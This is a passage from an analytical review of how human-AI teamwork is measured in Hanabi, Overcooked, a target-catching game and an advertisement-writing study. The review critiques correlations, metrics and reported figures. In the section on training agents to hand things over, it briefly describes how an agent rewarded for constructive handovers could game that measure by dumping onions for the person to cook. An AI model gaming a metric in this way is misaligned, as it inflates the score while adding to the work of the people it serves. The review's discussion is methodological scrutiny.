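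| Measure | With RandomBot | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the person and the AI | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play score, agents from other methods | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Entropy of moves | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Entropy of move-response pairs | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Instantaneous coordination (curved fit) | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discarding a card known to fit | −0.45 | −0.20 |
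| Playing a card known not to fit | 0.33 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Playing a card known to fit | 0.42 | 0.17 |

For move-response pairs without RandomBot, the appendix gives 0.32 instead of 0.23.

Siu and colleagues conclude that the score people achieve with an AI predicts their rating of it less well than several measures taken without people. But the comparison is not quite fair. Each AI-only measure has one value per agent, so without RandomBot its correlation uses only seven values of that measure, no matter how many people gave ratings. The human-AI score varies from person to person and includes the luck of the cards. An agent's average score across all its human partners might predict ratings better, but Siu and colleagues do not report that correlation. Instantaneous coordination also has an advantage over the other measures because it was fitted with a curve, which can fit seven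 or eight values more closely than a straight line.

Some of the correlations mainly reflect which agents were included. With RandomBot included, people seem to like partners that play cards known not to fit, probably because RandomBot loses so quickly that it rarely learns which of its cards don't fit. When Siu and colleagues left out both RandomBot and HolmesBot, whose games are also short, the correlation became negative. They also write that a one-percentage-point increase in discarding playable cards causes a nine-point drop in the teamwork rating. But the non-random agents ranged only from about 0% to 0.5% on this measure, so a one-point increase is larger than any difference between them, and a correlation across seven agents cannot establish causation.

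SmartBot and Other-Play also barely differ on these measures, although experienced players had found them very different in 2021. Their entropies were 2.73 and 2.74, and their instantaneous coordination was 0.37 and 0.36. SmartBot discarded playable cards slightly more often, while Other-Play more often played cards that could not fit, given the information it had (1.2% of moves against 0.8%). Two agents can make the same mixture of moves and still differ in when they make them. A process measure, like a score, can miss a difference in behaviour that it doesn't record.

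### Moves that people found questionable

Participants in the larger study could press a button marked "Partner's Last Move was Questionable". The researchers deliberately gave no examples of such moves. The AI had discarded a card known to fit in 13% of the discards that participants flagged, and had played a card known not to fit in 43% of the plays they flagged. In games between AIs, the non-random agents made each of these mistakes in at most about 1% of their moves.

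Siu and colleagues see this as strong evidence that people react badly to such moves. The evidence would be stronger if they had compared the clicks with how often the agents made these mistakes in games with people, which may differ from the rate in games between AIs. The other 87% of clicks after discards were for moves that the researchers' definition did not count as bad, and some of these moves may have broken a convention that the person expected the AI to follow. The button ties each judgement to a move in the log, so a researcher could check this against the preceding hints.

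### Whether the scores differed in the larger study

The study has no table of human-AI scores by agent. In the appendix, Siu and colleagues write that Other-Play and Any-Play scored lower with people than the off-belief agents did, although these two had scored higher with unrelated AIs. Other-Play averaged 16.4 points with AIs from other methods, while the three off-belief agents averaged between 12.5 and 14.8. People also gave the off-belief agents some of the highest teamwork ratings and the other two low ones, so the human-AI scores and the ratings were consistent here. The researchers report no test of the difference between these agents.

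The high ratings for off-belief agents also show that people did not dislike Other-Play in 2021 simply because it was a learned agent. Learned agents can score reasonably well with strangers. In *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, Kantack (2021) trained an agent with a program that imitated his own decisions. The agent averaged 16.5 points with people it had never played with.

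Siu and colleagues describe the teamwork ratings of SmartBot and Other-Play in the larger study as comparable, which does not support their 2021 result, although they say it largely does. In 2021 they found comparable scores but a clear preference for SmartBot, and their 2025 paper refers elsewhere to Other-Play's poor ratings in that experiment.

The participants' experience may explain the change. In 2021, about two thirds of the participants considered themselves experienced, and the rest rated the two agents similarly. In 2025, only 93 of 241 rated their familiarity with the game at 4 or more out of 7, and many had never played. A group with so many beginners could rate the agents alike even if experts still preferred SmartBot. Siu and colleagues could test this by splitting the ratings by familiarity, but they leave that to future work. The way participants compared the agents may also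 matter. Everyone in 2021 compared SmartBot directly with Other-Play, but in 2025 each person met only two of the eight agents, so few can have met both.

### Games with three older AIs

Fukushima and colleagues re-analysed human-AI games from a 2017 study in which 228 people played with one or more of three rule-based agents. Outer gives hints that add information. Intentional chooses each hint based on what the hint should lead the person to do. Full does the same, and also treats the person's hints as signals to play or discard.

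Scores differed clearly between some of these agents. Under the standard rule, teams averaged 2.9 points with Outer and 12.1 with Intentional. The logs help to explain why. People took similar risks with all three agents: the cards they played had an average literal failure risk of 38% to 41%. But 34% of their plays failed with Outer, compared with 18% with Intentional and 14% with Full. Plays made straight after a hint failed 31% of the time with Outer and about 8% with either of the others. Outer's hints ruled out more possibilities across the whole hand, but the cards they pointed to were less often playable. If people treat a hint as an instruction to play, a hint that rules out more possibilities can be worse.

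Two participants supplied 53% of the human plays, so they could have skewed these averages. But the difference between Outer and the other two agents remained when the researchers excluded these two people, and when they compared the same person's games with different agents.

People's convention gap was similar with Intentional and Full, and the researchers could not say which was higher because the order depended on how they weighted the participants. The agents themselves, however, played very differently. Intentional took a literal risk in 4 of its 4,979 plays. Full's plays had an average risk of 32%, and 15% of them failed. Someone who studied only the human plays in the log, and not the agents' plays, could have thought the two agents were nearly equivalent.

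The same measure can reveal differences between language models. Fukushima and colleagues also had several models play shortened games with a new version of Full. 96% of the time, GPT-5.4 played cards that were certain to fit. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini did so 71% of the time, and most of its gambles failed. No people played in these games, and the researchers ran only one series of 50 games for each pairing.

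### A comparison with human partners

In the Hanabi experiment in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, 94 students each played two games with another person, two with the rule-based agent Piers and two with Rainbow, an agent that had learned by playing with Piers. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) found that most Rainbow agents trained with rule-based partners played well only with the partners they had trained with, although training with one particular partner led to play that generalised much better to others.

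After each pair of games, the students filled in the study's two questionnaires, rating each statement from 1 to 6. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner, for example that it made clear what it wanted to achieve. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the team, the partner's contribution and the student's own contribution.

| Scale | Human partner | Piers | Rainbow |
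|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming perception | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Own contribution (part of teaming perception) | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Students rated Piers almost as highly as a human partner. The difference was small on perceived cooperativity and not significant on teaming perception. They rated Rainbow much lower on both. Before the students filled in the questionnaires, the researchers had told them whether each partner was a person or an AI. Knowing this may explain part of the gap between Piers and people, but it cannot explain the much larger gap between Piers and Rainbow, since both were AIs.

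Students rated their own contribution almost the same whichever partner they had. Hanabi forces players to cooperate, so their contribution may have been similar each time, but the researchers also suspect that people judge themselves favourably whatever happens. A questionnaire may therefore not detect compensation, because a student who worked harder to make up for Rainbow's mistakes might give the same answers as one who did not.

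The researchers did not relate the ratings to the game scores and left that to future studies. The experiment therefore can't show whether the ratings capture differences that the game scores don't reflect, but it does show that people distinguish sharply between two AI partners after only two games with each.

### Whether ratings are evidence about the AI

One view is that ratings measure how people feel, and that researchers should not use them to describe an AI. The strongest support for this is that different people rated the same agent differently. In 2021, experts rated Other-Play much lower than beginners did. Results also influence ratings. In that experiment, people's judgement of how well the team was playing correlated weakly with the score (r = 0.28), so a lucky deal could make a partner look better. The behaviours that Siu and colleagues measured also left most of the variation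 in the 2025 teamwork ratings unexplained. Without RandomBot, the best of their measures accounted for only about 11% of it (0.33²).

The other view is that people notice things that scores and simple counts miss. Participants' blind preference for SmartBot in 2021 showed a difference in the agents' behaviour that the scores did not. The experts' harsher ratings may even be the better evidence, because experts give hints that rely on conventions and so find out whether the partner follows them, while a beginner who gives only literal hints may never see the difference. Experts and beginners would then disagree because they had seen different parts of Other-Play's behaviour.

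This second view is convincing, but ratings, like scores, can show that a difference exists without showing what it is. People's comments and button clicks are more useful because they point to something specific that researchers can check.

Researchers could use the game logs to test, for instance, the complaint that Other-Play threw information away. Siu and colleagues suggest that future studies measure "positive listening", or whether a message changes what the receiver does. For each hint that pointed to a playable card, researchers could count the turns until the AI played it. The complaint would be accurate if Other-Play took longer than SmartBot after similar hints, but if both were equally quick, the experts' frustration would need another explanation.

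## Overcooked: people who do their partner's share of the work

Hanabi players depend on each other's hints, so a player whose partner contributes nothing can't do well. In the cooking game Overcooked, the kitchen's layout determines how much the players need each other. In some kitchens, one player can do all the work while the other stands still, and both receive the full reward.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, introduced a simplified version of the video game Overcooked for testing AI partners. Two cooks move around a small grid, and each can carry one object at a time. They put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 time steps, pour it into a dish and take it to the serving counter. Each soup earns both players 20 points, no matter who did the work.

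### Kitchens for one cook or two

Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the cooks. One can reach only the onions and dishes, and the other can reach only the pots and the serving counter, so neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, a walkway runs around a long central counter, so either cook can reach everything they need. Passing onions across the counter saves walking but isn't necessary.

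*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) compares teams in these two kitchens. It describes cooperation as required in Forced Coordination ("the required kitchen" below) and not required in Counter Circuit ("the optional kitchen").

A person can fully cover for an idle partner only in the optional kitchen. Carroll and colleagues estimated that one person working alone there could earn about 180 points in 1,200 time steps. That rate would give about 60 points, or three soups, in the 400-step games they used for people playing with AIs. Two teams would therefore both score 60 if one person made three soups alone while their AI stood in a corner, and another person made three at an easier pace by sharing the work equally with a different AI.

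### Compensation in real games

Some AI partners do sit idle at times. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tried the agents from Carroll and colleagues' online demonstration in Cramped Room, a small kitchen where both cooks can do every step. When the human player did something unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters, the agents stood still in corners or repeatedly put an onion down and picked it up again, even though they had the skills to make the next soup.

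Training can also produce an idle partner directly. Carroll and colleagues trained some agents with a program that imitated recorded human play. In most kitchens, agents that practised only with a competent imitation never learned to play well, and the imitation earned the reward alone. The researchers solved this by starting the agents with self-play and gradually switching them to the imitation. They did not need to do this in Forced Coordination, where an agent earns nothing until it learns its part.

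People also compensated in smaller ways. In Coordination Ring, a kitchen with a narrow circular path, agents trained by self-play usually moved as if everyone would walk in one direction. They kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way. In Cramped Room, these agents always took the same route to deliver a soup, even with someone in the way, and people learned to stay clear of it. Carroll and colleagues reported these as informal observations and did not count how often they happened.

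These adjustments may have reduced the differences in score. In the user study, 60 people each played in all five kitchens with one of three types of agent. The agents trained with imitated human play scored higher than those trained by self-play (p = 0.01) and those trained in a small population of agents (p < 0.01), but their lead was smaller than in tests with a simulated human. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people worked out how to get good results from the less accommodating agents, which the simulated human couldn't do.

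The researchers had removed 41 games in which people made no real attempt to cook and mostly watched the AI or got in its way. With those games included, the lead over the self-play agents was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

### Following one onion

Biswas and colleagues wanted a process measure that would show whether the partners had used each other's work. They borrowed a way of describing actions from automated planning. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before a player can do it, and *effects*, which are true afterwards. For example, putting an onion on the counter has the effect "onion on counter", which is a precondition for picking it up.

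An *interdependence* exists when an effect of one player's action is a precondition of a later action by the other. If player j acts at time t₀ and player i acts k steps later, the condition is

effects(aⱼ at t₀) ∩ preconditions(aᵢ at t₀ + k) ≠ ∅

Player j is the giver and player i is the receiver. In these kitchens, j usually hands i an onion or a dish.

The table follows an onion through a successful handover. The time steps are invented.

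| Time step | Player | Action | Where the onion is afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Person | Takes an onion from the supply | In the person's hands |
| 14 | Person | Puts it on the counter | On the counter |
| 21 | AI | Picks it up | In the AI's hands |
| 26 | AI | Drops it in the pot | In the soup |

The actions at steps 14 and 21 form an interdependence, with the person as giver and the AI as receiver. To decide whether it was useful, Biswas and colleagues apply two more tests:

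- The interdependence is *goal-reaching* if the object goes on to contribute to the goal. This onion passes because it ends up in a soup.
- It is *non-looping* if the giver never gets the object back in the same state and the receiver had never held it in that state before. This onion passes because it went from the person to the AI and did not return.

An interdependence that passes both tests is a *constructive interdependence*. If the AI had carried the onion to another counter and left it there for the rest of the game, the handover would not have been goal-reaching. If the AI had put the onion back and the person had picked it up again, the handover would have looped. Without the rule against looping, two players could appear to work closely together by passing one onion back and forth all game.

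Biswas and colleagues also count *trigger actions*, which could start an interdependence. Putting an onion on the counter is one, whether or not the partner picks it up. They can then calculate how many of one player's triggers the other failed to take up.

### Games between people and four agents

The study tested four agents with closely related training methods. Each method first uses self-play to build a population of varied practice partners, then trains one agent to play with them. FCP, from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), also includes earlier, less skilled versions of these partners. MEP rewards the population for being varied, HSP adds partners with hidden preferences meant to resemble human ones, and COLE keeps changing the population as training continues.

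The participants were university students, and most had never played Overcooked. The table shows averages over their games. I divided the constructive interdependencies by the number of soups, at 20 points per soup.

| Agent | Kitchen | Reward | Constructive interdependencies | Per soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | Optional | 76.2 | 1.89 | 0.50 |
| MEP | Optional | 50.0 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| HSP | Optional | 41.1 | 1.38 | 0.67 |
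| FCP | Optional | 22.6 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| COLE | Required | 56.9 | 11.37 | 4.0 |
| MEP | Required | 44.1 | 8.69 | 3.9 |
| HSP | Required | 60.6 | 12.05 | 4.0 |
| FCP | Required | 35.3 | 7.06 | 4.0 |

In the required kitchen, teams with higher rewards also had more constructive interdependencies (r = 0.81). In the optional kitchen, the correlation was weak (r = 0.19). The best MEP team and the best HSP team there both scored 80, but the MEP team had 1.3 constructive interdependencies and the HSP team had 3.5.

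People started 52% to 67% of the interdependencies in the optional kitchen, depending on the agent, and the agents failed to take up 70% to 98% of those. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the agents often reject attempts to cooperate.

The word "reject" is too strong, because people can perform a trigger action without meaning it as an invitation, for example by putting down an onion to free their hands for a dish. Even in the required kitchen, where the agents could not make soup without using what people passed them, they left 37% to 41% of the triggers unused. The increase from about 40% to between 70% and 98% is therefore better evidence than the high percentages alone.

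The percentages also suggest that people adapted to FCP more than it adapted to them. FCP took up fewer than 2% of people's triggers, yet its teams averaged 0.97 constructive interdependencies per game. People would have had to put down about 60 objects per game for FCP's pickups to explain that figure. More probably, most handovers involved the person picking up what FCP had put down. Separate counts for each direction would show whether this is right.

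### Reward as a ranking and as a measure of cooperation

The weak correlation means that reward was a poor measure of cooperation in the optional kitchen, but it could still be used to rank the agents. Teams with COLE averaged 76 points and teams with FCP averaged 23, a difference of more than two and a half soups. Across the four agents' averages, reward and constructive interdependence correlate at about 0.8, although four agents are too few to make that figure reliable.

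It is less certain that the ranking would hold in another study. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also had people play in Counter Circuit with agents from these four methods, and ranked HSP first, followed by FCP, MEP and COLE. Biswas and colleagues' order by reward is almost the reverse: COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP. Differences in the agents' training or in the participants could explain this, since two agents from the same method need not behave alike.

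A better way to test whether the agents helped would be to have people play alone as well, as Kulveit and colleagues propose for team evaluations in general. If Biswas and colleagues' games lasted 400 steps, Carroll and colleagues' estimate suggests that a capable person could have earned about 60 points alone. Only the teams with COLE scored higher. But most of these participants were new to the game, so their own solo scores would be the right comparison.

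The strong correlation in the required kitchen is also less impressive than it looks, because much of it follows from the layout. Each soup there needs three onions and a dish, and all four must cross the counter, so the table shows about four constructive interdependencies per soup with every agent. Counting them is nearly the same as counting soups. The correlation is only 0.81, so some individual games must depart from this ratio.

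In the optional kitchen, COLE's teams had the most constructive interdependencies in total, but FCP's had the most per soup. A researcher comparing how cooperative the agents are would need to choose between these measures. The total is higher for teams that cook more, while the count per soup can make a weak team look cooperative because it finished so few soups.

The study is also small. Biswas and colleagues report 36 participants in one place and a final sample of 31 in another, apparently because five of the 36 were in a pilot. If each correlation was calculated from 31 independent teams, the 95% intervals run from about −0.18 to 0.51 in the optional kitchen and from 0.64 to 0.90 in the required one. The correlations would then differ reliably between the kitchens, but the one in the optional kitchen could still be moderate.

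### Partners that do not compensate

The researchers also tested the agents in the optional kitchen with a *scripted partner*, a program with fixed behaviour that stands in for the human. It put onions on the counter and left the agent to pick them up, cook them and serve the soup. It could not take over these tasks if the agent failed to do them.

Across 50 games, MEP averaged 43 points and COLE 36, while HSP and FCP scored nothing. MEP left 76% of the script's triggers unused and COLE 89%, while HSP and FCP used none. Constructive interdependencies were rare even for the more successful agents. COLE averaged 0.60, and MEP's average is 0.83 in the table but 1.83 in the text.

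HSP scored 41 points with people, and FCP scored 23. The contrast with zero is the study's best evidence that people compensated for their AI partner, since they could make soup themselves when the AI did not. The scores do not show how much of the work people did, but a count of who placed each onion and who served each soup would show this.

Lack of cooperation alone can't explain the zeros. In self-play, two copies of FCP earned 60 points in the optional kitchen without a single interdependence, so the agent can make soup without help. Something about the script, perhaps the onions piling up on the counter, must have stopped it from doing so.

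The self-play games also include the clearest example of teams that scored the same but behaved differently. In the optional kitchen, two copies of COLE and two copies of HSP each earned 120 points as a pair, but the COLE pair averaged 10.23 constructive interdependencies and the HSP pair only 1.82. Each pair made six soups per game, so COLE's copies passed something useful about 1.7 times per soup and HSP's about 0.3 times. No person played in these games, so human adaptation cannot explain the equal scores.

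In a third test, the partner was a model trained to imitate human play. In the optional kitchen, HSP scored highest with this partner, at 160 points. MEP scored 140, and COLE and FCP scored 100 each. With real people, COLE scored highest, and every agent scored much lower than it had with the model. At least in this kitchen, scores with the model were a poor predictor of which agent would do best with people.

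Several of these numbers need checking. The text gives MEP's 140 points as the highest reward with the human model, but the table lists 160 for HSP. MEP's constructive interdependencies are the same in self-play and with the human model (1.05 in the optional kitchen and 29.5 in the required one), although its rewards differ by 40 points in both kitchens. This looks like a copying error. Two copies of COLE earned 200 points in the required kitchen. That is ten soups, which should need 40 handovers, but the table lists only 30.43. The results with people are more consistent, at about four handovers per soup.

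### When working separately makes sense

The HSP pair made few handovers but matched the COLE pair's score, so a low count is not always a fault. Two cooks who mostly make their own soups can do as well as two who pass ingredients. Handing over an onion takes time, and the partner must notice the onion, so someone cooking with an unfamiliar AI may reasonably prefer to carry it to the pot themselves.

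The measure also leaves out help that involves no object. A person who steps aside for an AI in Coordination Ring is cooperating, but no object passes between them. Biswas and colleagues plan to extend the measure to other kinds of interdependence.

An unused onion can also have different causes. An agent may have learned to work alone, or it may not know what to do with an onion in an unfamiliar place. Gessler and colleagues' experiments suggest that the second cause is common in Overcooked. They trained ten agents for each kitchen by self-play and paired each with every other. They then trained ten more, but started their practice games from situations recorded in games between different agents. Each agent still practised only with itself, so no two agents could develop a shared convention.

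| Kitchen | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play score after training with varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In the last three kitchens, cross-play scores rose sharply once the agents had practised starting from more varied situations. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures with new partners in these kitchens come from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible conventions. Their conclusion fits Forced Coordination best, where the gap between self-play and cross-play fell from 61 points to 8. In Coordination Ring, a gap of 71 points remained because self-play scores also rose, to 269. Conventions about which way to walk may explain some of that gap.

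The cause matters little to the human player, because the onion stays on the counter either way, but a developer needs to know it to fix the agent. An agent that has never seen an onion on the counter needs more varied training, while one that can use the onion but doesn't needs an incentive to do so. Researchers could distinguish the two by starting a game with onions already on the counter and no active partner, then checking whether the agent uses them.

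### Which kitchens can tell agents apart

Gessler and colleagues argue that standard Overcooked is unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. Both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so neither has to tell the other anything. In the Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages layouts, even ordinary self-play agents did as well with unfamiliar partners as with copies of themselves, so a better method could show almost no advantage.

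Wang and colleagues tested agents with a varied set of artificial partners and found that the training methods differed little in the Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination kitchens. The differences were larger in new kitchens where the cooks had to pass ingredients in both directions or prepare several recipes. *CooT* (2025), which tests agents that adapt to a partner during play, likewise found that simple methods were often enough where the cooks could work independently.

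This makes it hard to choose a kitchen for comparing agents. In Forced Coordination, a high reward guarantees that both partners took part, but the kitchen may be too simple to distinguish good agents from better ones. Agents can differ more in Counter Circuit, but a person can hide some of those differences by doing the AI's work.

Some partners are also harder to play with than others, and Wang and colleagues' own score adjusts for this. It divides the team's reward by the reward the same partner gets with an agent trained specially for it. If a partner can reach 80 points with its specially trained agent and reaches 60 with the agent under test, the score is 0.75. This makes results with weak and strong partners easier to compare, but it still measures the team's result, so it can't show whether the agent or its partner did the work.

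Gessler and colleagues' replacement benchmark, OvercookedV2, makes it harder for one cook to cover for the other. In some of its kitchens, only one cook can see which recipe the team must prepare, and the other has to cook it. If the information doesn't reach the second cook, that cook can only guess, and the team loses points for wrong deliveries.

In one such kitchen, self-play agents averaged 154 points with themselves and −55 with other agents. Training from varied starts raised the score with other agents only to −17, so unfamiliar situations were no longer the main problem. In another kitchen, where a cook can reveal the recipe by putting the right ingredients in the pot, the same training raised that score from 36 to 112. These tests paired only AI agents, and it is still unknown how well people would compensate for a partner that fails to share the recipe.

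### Training agents to hand things over

Biswas and colleagues suggest that ordinary training gives agents little reason to discover cooperation when working alone already pays. Passing an onion helps only if the partner picks it up, so an agent that tries it with an unprepared partner wastes time and learns to stop. They therefore added constructive interdependence to the reward:

r = r(task) + α × r(teaming)

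They set α to 0.3 and trained FCP, MEP and HSP for 5 million time steps. The number of constructive interdependencies increased during training with all three methods, but hardly changed with the ordinary reward. The task reward was about the same in both cases.

This shows that the agents can learn to produce more of what the metric counts, but not that they became better partners, because the experiment reports only training curves and no person played with the new agents. If the handovers had made the teams more efficient, one might have expected the task reward to rise.

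Once agents train on a measure, a high value is weaker evidence of the quality it was meant to capture. The non-looping rule prevents an agent from collecting rewards by passing the same onion back and forth, but the agent can still put every onion on the counter when the pot is one step away. If a person then picks up each onion and cooks it, every handover counts as constructive, although the AI has only given the person more to do.

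A test of the retrained agents would therefore need measures not used in training, such as the number of steps the person walks per soup and how hard the person found the work. Developers could also reduce α to zero towards the end of training, as Carroll and colleagues did with the small rewards they gave for useful steps such as putting an onion in the pot. The agent would then keep passing onions only where this helped to deliver more soup.

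Another option is to let the person choose how to divide the work. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) trained an agent with adjustable rewards for placing onions, filling dishes and delivering soups. Before a game, a player can encourage or discourage each of these actions. Participants found the AI more effective and more enjoyable when they could control its behaviour. With this agent, a person who delivers every soup may have chosen that job, so an uneven division of labour in the log would not by itself be evidence that they were compensating for the agent.

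## Experiments that vary the partner's behaviour or only its label

Training gave the Overcooked agents many habits at once, so it is hard to say which habit raised or lowered a team's score. Researchers have more control if they write the partner's rules themselves, change one at a time, and check whether the team's result changes. They can also keep the partner's behaviour the same and change only what people believe about it. If the team's result still changes, it is a false positive when used to detect differences in behaviour.

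### Five agents built from one program

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had people play a game with rule-based AI partners. Both players move around a circular arena and catch moving targets worth up to 15 points. The person clicks on a target, and the game steers them to the best place to intercept it. Only one player can catch each target, and the team score is the sum of both players' points. The arena holds at most 15 targets in one condition and five in the other, where the two players often want the same target.

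All five agents use the same planning program, which looks up to three catches ahead:

- Ignorant plans as if it were alone, so it may chase the target that the person is already chasing.
- Omit leaves alone any target that the person has clicked on or will catch on the way there.
- Divide is Omit with a further restriction to the half of the arena away from the person.
- Delay is Omit with a pause before each new move, matched to the person's own recent response times.
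- Bottom-Feeder is Omit with the values reversed, so it goes for the cheapest targets first.

The analysis covers 287 people. Each played with two of the five agents, for one three-minute round per agent in each condition. The agents changed colour between conditions, so participants had reason to think they had played with four different agents. After each pair of rounds, they rated both agents on eight statements and chose the one they preferred.

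The comparison between Ignorant and Omit isolates one trait, whether the AI respects the person's choice of target. Ignorant collected more points for itself than any other agent, and people collected the fewest when they played with it. The two effects roughly cancelled in the team score. Omit's teams scored slightly higher than Ignorant's with 15 targets and slightly lower with five.

Mayer and colleagues assessed such gaps with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference with how well they fit no difference. A factor below 1 favours no difference, but they counted only factors below 1/3 as moderate evidence for it. They report a factor below 1 for the gap with 15 targets, which doesn't settle whether the teams were equally good. They also describe the result as early evidence that considerate AI can improve team performance. Omit's small lead doesn't support that, though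 it does suggest that consideration did little harm to the team's performance.

People noticed the difference easily. With five targets, 82% of those who had played with both agents preferred Omit to Ignorant, and with 15 targets 71% did. The difference also appeared in the game logs, where Mayer and colleagues found that Ignorant made the most "steals", catching targets that the person was already pursuing.

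The rules of the game explain why the team score hardly moved. A caught target is not replaced until it would have left the arena anyway, so the supply of points doesn't depend on how the players behave, and points the AI takes from the person stay in the team's total. In Overcooked, people kept the score up by doing the AI's work. Here the AI's gains offset the person's losses without anyone having to adapt, so equal team scores don't by themselves show that people compensated for the AI. The players' separate scores, which the game displays, are enough to show that the AI scored more and the person less.

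### The effect of each further trait

Divide, Delay and Bottom-Feeder each add one change to Omit, so the fairest way to test each change is to compare that agent with Omit. The table shows how many people preferred the changed agent.

| Change to Omit | Preferred to Omit, five targets | Preferred to Omit, 15 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the person's target (Ignorant) | 18% | 29% |
| Keeps to the other half of the arena (Divide) | 43% | 71% |
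| Waits before moving (Delay) | 23% | 35% |
| Takes the cheapest targets (Bottom-Feeder) | 56% | 16% |

If each pair of agents was assigned equally often, only about 29 people compared any given pair, so figures such as 43% and 56% can't be distinguished from an even split.

A trait that was harmless with five targets could be unpopular with 15. With five, Bottom-Feeder left the valuable targets to the person and still had something useful to do. With 15, it spent its time on nearly worthless targets while better ones left the arena, and people rated it the least competent of the five agents. With five targets, people scored more points with Delay than with any other agent, yet about three quarters of those who compared it with Omit chose Omit.

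The team score and people's opinions therefore reflected different traits. Respect for the person's target showed clearly in the ratings, the choices and the steals, but not in the team score. The preference for low-value targets may have affected the score but not people's opinions. With five targets, Omit's teams scored higher than Bottom-Feeder's, while people were about evenly divided between the two agents, though Mayer and colleagues report no test of the difference in score. Neither measure captured every difference between the agents. People gave all five similar ratings for "I understood the bot's intentions", although the agents followed quite different rules.

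The researchers fitted a model to predict which of two agents a person would prefer. Neither the person's own score nor the AI's score helped to predict the choice. People favoured agents whose score was close to their own and, with five targets, agents that stole less. Measures from the game predicted 62% of choices correctly, while questionnaire ratings predicted 84% with five targets and 81% with 15. The ratings had an unfair advantage, because people gave them just before choosing and probably wanted their choice to match. The 62% figure is more informative for a developer, who could calculate the game measures from the logs without asking anyone.

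### Writing advertisements with a person or an AI

The person and the AI do the same kind of work in the game, but in an office task they can divide the work differently. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent. Each team had 40 minutes to produce as many good advertisements as it could for a think tank's annual report.

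Partners shared a screen where they could chat, edit the text, choose a picture or generate a new one. The AI, built on the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, could do everything a person could except submit an advertisement. Every ten seconds, it received a prompt to decide whether to act. Participants learned only afterwards whether their partner was a person or an AI.

Ju and Aral report that people with an AI partner sent 25% more task-oriented messages, delegated 17% more work and made 62% fewer direct edits to the text. All three figures need some explanation:

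- The 25% refers to the share of messages about content or process. People with an AI partner also sent more messages altogether, so the number of task-oriented messages rose much more than 25%.
- Delegation is the share of the text that the partner wrote. It rose from 50% to 58%. In all-human teams it has to average 50%, since one partner's share is whatever the other left. The AI could also write without being asked, so some of this "delegation" may have been the AI's initiative.
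- The paper's introduction puts the fall in edits at 73%. The estimated difference is about 1,032 edits per person, and 62% is that number divided by the constant in the regression, which is not the average for all-human teams. The 73% would fit an average of about 1,400.

A separate group of people rated the text and picture of each advertisement from 1 to 7. Text from human-AI teams scored 0.33 points higher, and their pictures scored 0.13 points lower. The raters' stated likelihood of clicking didn't differ. Because the AI partner improved the text but worsened the pictures, a single overall score would have hidden much of its effect. The human-AI teams' texts were also more alike, which can't be detected by rating each advertisement separately.

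People with an AI partner each submitted 50% more advertisements than people with a human partner. But teams of one person and an AI submitted fewer advertisements than teams of two people, with an average of about 5.8 compared with about 7.6. An employer who pays by the hour would care about output per person, while someone comparing the AI with a human partner would care about output per team. The experiment had no group of people working alone, so it can't show how much either kind of partner added.

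### From the way people worked to the results

Ju and Aral then ran 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared about 4.9 million times and received 7,546 clicks. Ads with better text got more clicks per view, and those with better pictures had a lower cost per click. Ads from human-AI teams and all-human teams performed about equally, which Ju and Aral attribute to the human-AI teams' better text being offset by the all-human teams' better pictures.

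That explanation isn't needed to account for the result. A text advantage of 0.33 points should raise the share of views that lead to a click by only about 0.002 percentage points, from a base of 0.15%. The margin of error for the difference between the two kinds of team was about 0.008 percentage points, so the experiment could not have detected such a gain even with nothing to offset it. The regression also holds the ratings of text and pictures constant, so its estimate of almost zero is the difference that remains after the two supposedly opposing effects have been removed.

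The link between working style and quality is also weaker than it appears from the headline figures. Among people with an AI partner, those who delegated more of the writing to it got better ratings for text but not reliably better ones for pictures. Going from no delegation to complete delegation corresponds to an increase of 0.30 points in text quality. Delegation actually rose by about eight percentage points, which would account for roughly 0.025 of the 0.33-point improvement. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as better wording in the parts the AI wrote.

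In their abstract, Ju and Aral also credit task-oriented communication with higher productivity in human-AI teams. In the printed regression, a larger share of task-oriented messages is associated with fewer advertisements when the partner is a person (a slope of −4.19). The slope is 4.69 higher when the partner is an AI, which makes it about +0.5. Someone who sends only task-oriented messages to an AI is therefore predicted to produce only about half an advertisement more than someone who sends none. The same calculation for text quality gives a gain of about 0.33 points. As Ju and Aral acknowledge, none of these links shows cause and effect, because people chose how to work. Someone at ease with AI may both delegate more and write better advertisements.

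### What people thought their partner was

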